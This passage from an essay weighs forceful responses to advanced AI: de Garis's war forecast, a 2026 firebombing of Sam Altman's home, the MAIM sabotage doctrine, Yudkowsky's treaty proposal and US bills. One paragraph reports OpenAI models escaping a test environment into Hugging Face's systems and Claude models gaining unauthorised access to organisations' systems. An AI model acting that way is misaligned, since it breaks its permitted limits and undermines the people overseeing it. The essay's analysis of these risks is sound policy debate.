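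The calculation also compares killing only with doing nothing, although the Terrans could try to win an election. De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, and they usually split between 40/60 and 60/40. He thought this even division would make the war more bitter. But a party with half the electorate behind it could take power without a coup, and recent surveys in Britain and the United States suggest that the Terrans could win. A law against building artilects would still have to stop Cosmists who carried on in secret or in another country, so the dispute could turn violent after the vote.

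### How de Garis reaches billions of deaths

De Garis gets his death toll from a graph of major wars. He puts the Napoleonic Wars at one million deaths, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million. Extending the curve to the late 21st century gives billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

The points on de Garis's graph imply that the death toll of the largest wars doubled about every 21 years between 1815 and 1945, if the Second World War killed 75 million people. At that rate, a war in 2090 would kill about 9.3 billion, more than are alive today. The same curve gives 1.1 billion deaths for a war in 2026, but no war since 1945 has killed a tenth as many people as the Second World War. De Garis also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed perhaps 20 million people by 1864. Including it would leave almost no rise on the graph between 1864 and 1918.

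The extrapolation is worthless as a forecast, but he doesn't need it to show that such a war is possible, because a large nuclear war could already kill billions through blast, fire and famine. He does need to show that a dispute over AI would start such a war, and a graph of past deaths is no evidence of that.

The transhumanist Giulio Prisco replied that Cosmists would not start the war, because education and civilisation are making humanity gentler. Abbott (2012), in *Transhumanism's Dark Side*, quotes the reply and finds Prisco's dreams equally frightening and fascinating. Prisco's reply doesn't answer de Garis, because in de Garis's scenario the Terrans attack first, when the Cosmists won't stop building.

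In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, de Garis says he is both a Cosmist and a Terran. Many of his listeners seemed equally torn, which is a reason for hope, because people drawn to both sides are less likely to kill for one of them.

### Violence so far

The sociologist James Hughes, a left-leaning transhumanist, warned in 2012 that violent confrontation was becoming more likely. Secular and religious groups on the left and the right had all come to believe that technology would decide humanity's fate, and people who believe this may think ordinary laws no longer matter. Hughes pointed to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23, and to anarchists who had recently claimed attacks on nanotechnology laboratories. The anarchists' manifesto listed the Singularity Institute among dozens of targets.

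Hughes was puzzled that Singularitarians who feared extinction did so little beyond giving small sums to AI research. He thought this was because few of them had grown up with guns or served in the military, and they rarely lived near people who shared their views. He expected the danger to come from armed, close-knit groups waiting for the end of the world, especially on the religious right.

The best-documented attack of 2026 took place early on 10 April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. The fire burned a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, prosecutors say that he threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside, and that he carried a document about "our impending extinction" that named technology leaders.

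He faces state charges of attempted murder as well as federal explosives and weapons charges. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he had posted on the forum of the campaign group PauseAI two years earlier, but that the group said he wasn't a member. In June, police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July, a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), so the allegations were still a long way from trial.

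Two days after the fire, someone fired a shot from a car near the same house. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently discharging a firearm. The arrests are not evidence of a second attack over AI.

If the allegations are true, the firebombing closely resembles de Garis's third step, decades before the war he predicted. But de Garis imagined organised movements turning to killing, and so far the organised opponents of AI have mostly marched and lobbied. One group, Stop the AI Race, had recently held a peaceful demonstration outside the offices of OpenAI and Anthropic. In response to the attack, Altman called much of the criticism of his industry sincere and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

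Warnings about extinction can influence an unstable person, and some people conclude that they incite violence. That influence doesn't make the warnings false, and an attack by one person wouldn't be a sensible response to them. Several companies in at least two countries are building advanced AI, so killing one executive would leave the other companies working, and would probably turn the public against anyone who wanted them to stop.

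### States that threaten sabotage

Governments are far better equipped than individuals to stop an AI project by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments will threaten to do so, and that these threats could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the AI company Scale AI.

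Hendrycks and colleagues start from what a state would fear if its rival were about to build a superintelligence. The rival may keep control of the machine and gain weapons that let it dominate everyone else, or it may lose control, in which case the machine may kill everyone. The state is in danger either way, so it has good reason to disable the project first. Since every major power can expect this, none should risk an open bid for dominance. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

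A state could escalate gradually, first spying on the developers, then secretly corrupting their training runs or making their chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. The most extreme steps are attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing would probably be unnecessary, but they still want countries to build data centres far from cities in case it happens.

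"Superintelligence Strategy" considers a voluntary halt hopeless, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. It also rejects an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, since China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the project to succeed before responding. Burying the data centre wouldn't help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, leaving plenty of time for sabotage.

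MAIM has a weakness that mutual assured destruction does not. A state that starts a nuclear war expects to lose its cities, but a state whose AI project is sabotaged may lose little more than the project. David Abecassis, one of several critics, argues that this isn't enough to deter a determined rival. Suppose a state gains V if it reaches superintelligence and loses C if sabotage stops it. If the chance of sabotage is *s*, racing has a positive expected value unless

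*s* > V/(V + C).

If the prize is worth 100 times what the state has invested, rivals need at least a 99% chance of stopping the project to deter it. A lower chance is enough if they also threaten something else the state values. If the state would lose as much as the prize is worth, the chance need only be 50%. But threats on that scale make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the race. A state that has to defend its project against attack has less to spend on research, and it may avoid the most dangerous methods if rivals single them out. They propose treating fully automated AI research as the line no state may cross. Abecassis objects that such research might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in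 most forecasts this would take months or years.

The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues worry about attacks based on bad intelligence. If rivals watch ten large projects, and each has a 1% chance per year of being mistaken for a bid for dominance, there is a 63% chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race itself creates this danger and inspections would reduce it. They are right that rivals would be suspicious even without a theory of deterrence, but a doctrine that makes sabotage seem normal could make leaders quicker to order it.

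Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, which isn't a very comforting precedent. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran rebuilt, and in June 2025 the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Sabotage delayed the programme without settling the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues also see MAIM as a way to gain time until states can agree on limits and check that everyone keeps them.

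A peace that depends on threats of sabotage is coercive even if nobody dies. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the state pursuing dominance is the aggressor and that sabotage is self-defence. The main objection to Nonsuppression also treats the builders as aggressors.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky at first believed that greater intelligence would bring better ethics, but he began to doubt this within months of founding the Singularity Institute. He turned to Friendly AI, but he still expected careful programmers to solve the problem and still opposed regulation.

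By 2016 Yudkowsky was much less hopeful. In Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that outcomes were "not good by default", and that making them good would take hard work that the people in charge might have no immediate incentive to do. He had stopped using the word "singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

John Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky said he might put well-paid researchers on an island, where they could work on AI without publishing anything that hastened disaster. He didn't propose a ban. Computers were already everywhere, and he couldn't see how any law he might reasonably decree would delay AI for very long.

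In March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, many researchers called for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that this was too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wrote that governments should track every advanced chip and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025, proposes a treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Research into more efficient AI methods would be illegal. If a country refused to comply and built a dangerous data centre, the treaty's members would have to be ready to destroy it.

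One of his reasons for thinking a ban impossible became weaker between 2016 and 2023. Computers are still everywhere, but training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments can count these chips much more easily than they can inspect every office and home.

This advantage may not last. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, and better methods halve the number every year. In ten years it would need about 100, and in 14 years only about six. A treaty that policed only large data centres would be useless, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares set the limit so low and also want to outlaw research. Their treaty would therefore have to control what scientists study and publish, not just what companies build.

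### What he dropped and what he kept

| Premise | Yudkowsky around 2000 | Yudkowsky now |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can become far more intelligent than people | Accepts | Accepts |
| Nobody could restrain a hostile superintelligence | Accepts | Accepts |
| A superintelligence with the right goals would be very good for people | Accepts | Accepts, but thinks nobody knows how to build one |
| Greater intelligence brings better ethics | Accepts, then doubts | Rejects |
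| Haste is safer than delay | Accepts | Rejects |
| Careful developers can win the race | Accepts | Rejects |
| Nobody should start suppressing a technology by force | Accepts | Rejects for advanced AI |

He changed his mind about who could be trusted to build a superintelligence, but not about what one could do. If a machine will decide humanity's fate and nobody can correct it afterwards, losing confidence in its builders is reason enough to stop arguing that it should be built quickly and to call for a ban instead.

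His willingness to use force has a precedent from 1999, when he was ready to let one company conquer the world to stop nanotechnology from spreading. His reasoning about AI is similar, but he would now apply the rule to everyone.

Critics of the book have attacked its certainty more than its logic. In *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the case depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do little to defend this assumption. If progress is gradual, developers can find and fix problems in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar point. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method can work on every system too weak to escape and then fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and that nobody will get a second try.

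Events in the summer of 2026 give each side some support. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Developers discovered these failures in time to do something about them, as Collier would hope. But the failures came despite years of work on the problem, and much more capable models are on the way.

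Amodei rejects a halt for different reasons. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes him calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build it first, and he believes that people can build it safely. The first reason is weaker against Yudkowsky's treaty than against a voluntary pause, because the treaty would bind those states too. But they would have to sign it or be forced to comply, and an air strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that the treaty is meant to make unnecessary.

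### Government force in 2026

The United States government used a milder kind of force in June 2026. That month, President Trump set up a voluntary framework for evaluating models that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.

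The episode shows how quickly a government can act against a company within its borders. Making the two models unavailable for 19 days took no new law or violence. But good regulation requires more than speed. A company that doesn't know what standard it must meet can't easily comply or appeal, and officials could use the same power to punish a company they disliked.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence permanently, and introduced it in Congress later that month. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligence, and advanced AI development would stop until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years,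 and companies could be forced to dissolve under a "corporate death penalty".

The definition of superintelligence is too vague for a prison sentence to depend on it. The summary covers any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Today's best models arguably do that already, since they outperform experts at many kinds of mathematics, physics and programming. The sponsors' later press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses "exceeds" and "most domains" instead. This narrower wording may exclude current models, because they still fail at more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

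Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity or overthrow the government. That test is closer to what people fear but harder to apply, because an inspector can't safely let a system try.

A less drastic bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed outside verifiers. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by amuse on X, this rule applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent spending on AI development. The government could also impose emergency restrictions, subject to review, if a catastrophe seemed imminent. amuse on X mainly worries that there will be too few verifiers, and that the long queue would have the same effect as a ban.

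### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei proposed his own outline for a law on 30 November. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before they release it.
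- A government agency or an approved outside body tests the models, and officials can block any that pose an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, and officials can extend the wait.
- Models that reach a given level of ability must meet matching safety standards, or officials can stop their training or use.

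States could set stricter rules in many areas, and companies would remain liable for damage caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the law. This goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in September. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the draft would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, and critics complained that it overrode too much state law.

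David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't. The arithmetic partly supports him. A $10 million audit takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $10 billion, but half if it earns $20 million.

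But Amodei's principles are meant for companies at or near the frontier, so most small developers would never pay for such an audit. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if lawmakers later extended the rules to small models. Some safety advocates want this because people can download and modify these models with few safeguards.

Sacks had made a different argument in September. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they led the field, and that if their models frightened them they could slow down without anyone's permission. The challenge is fair, and Anthropic has since delayed training its next model. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Sacks suggested that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, yet in the same post he accused them of wanting to suspend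 antitrust law so they could form a cartel. Antitrust law may forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

The companies have something to gain. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) noted that both companies wanted to influence the rules before the midterm elections and to look responsible before selling shares to the public. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction also draws attention away from present harms, including the use of AI in war. These motives are a good reason to have someone else write the law, but they don't show that outside testing or a waiting period would be bad policy.

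Others think Amodei asks for too little. Casar replied that "blog posts are nice" but laws are better, and that people must ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic tries to set a good example on safety while racing to superintelligence, which encourages others to race. Amodei can answer that the others would race anyway, but any company in the race could give the same answer.

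None of these American laws would stop a developer in another country. Sanders and Casar want international agreements and export controls, but Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. If he is right and export controls aren't enough, a government determined to prevent superintelligence everywhere will have to consider the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.
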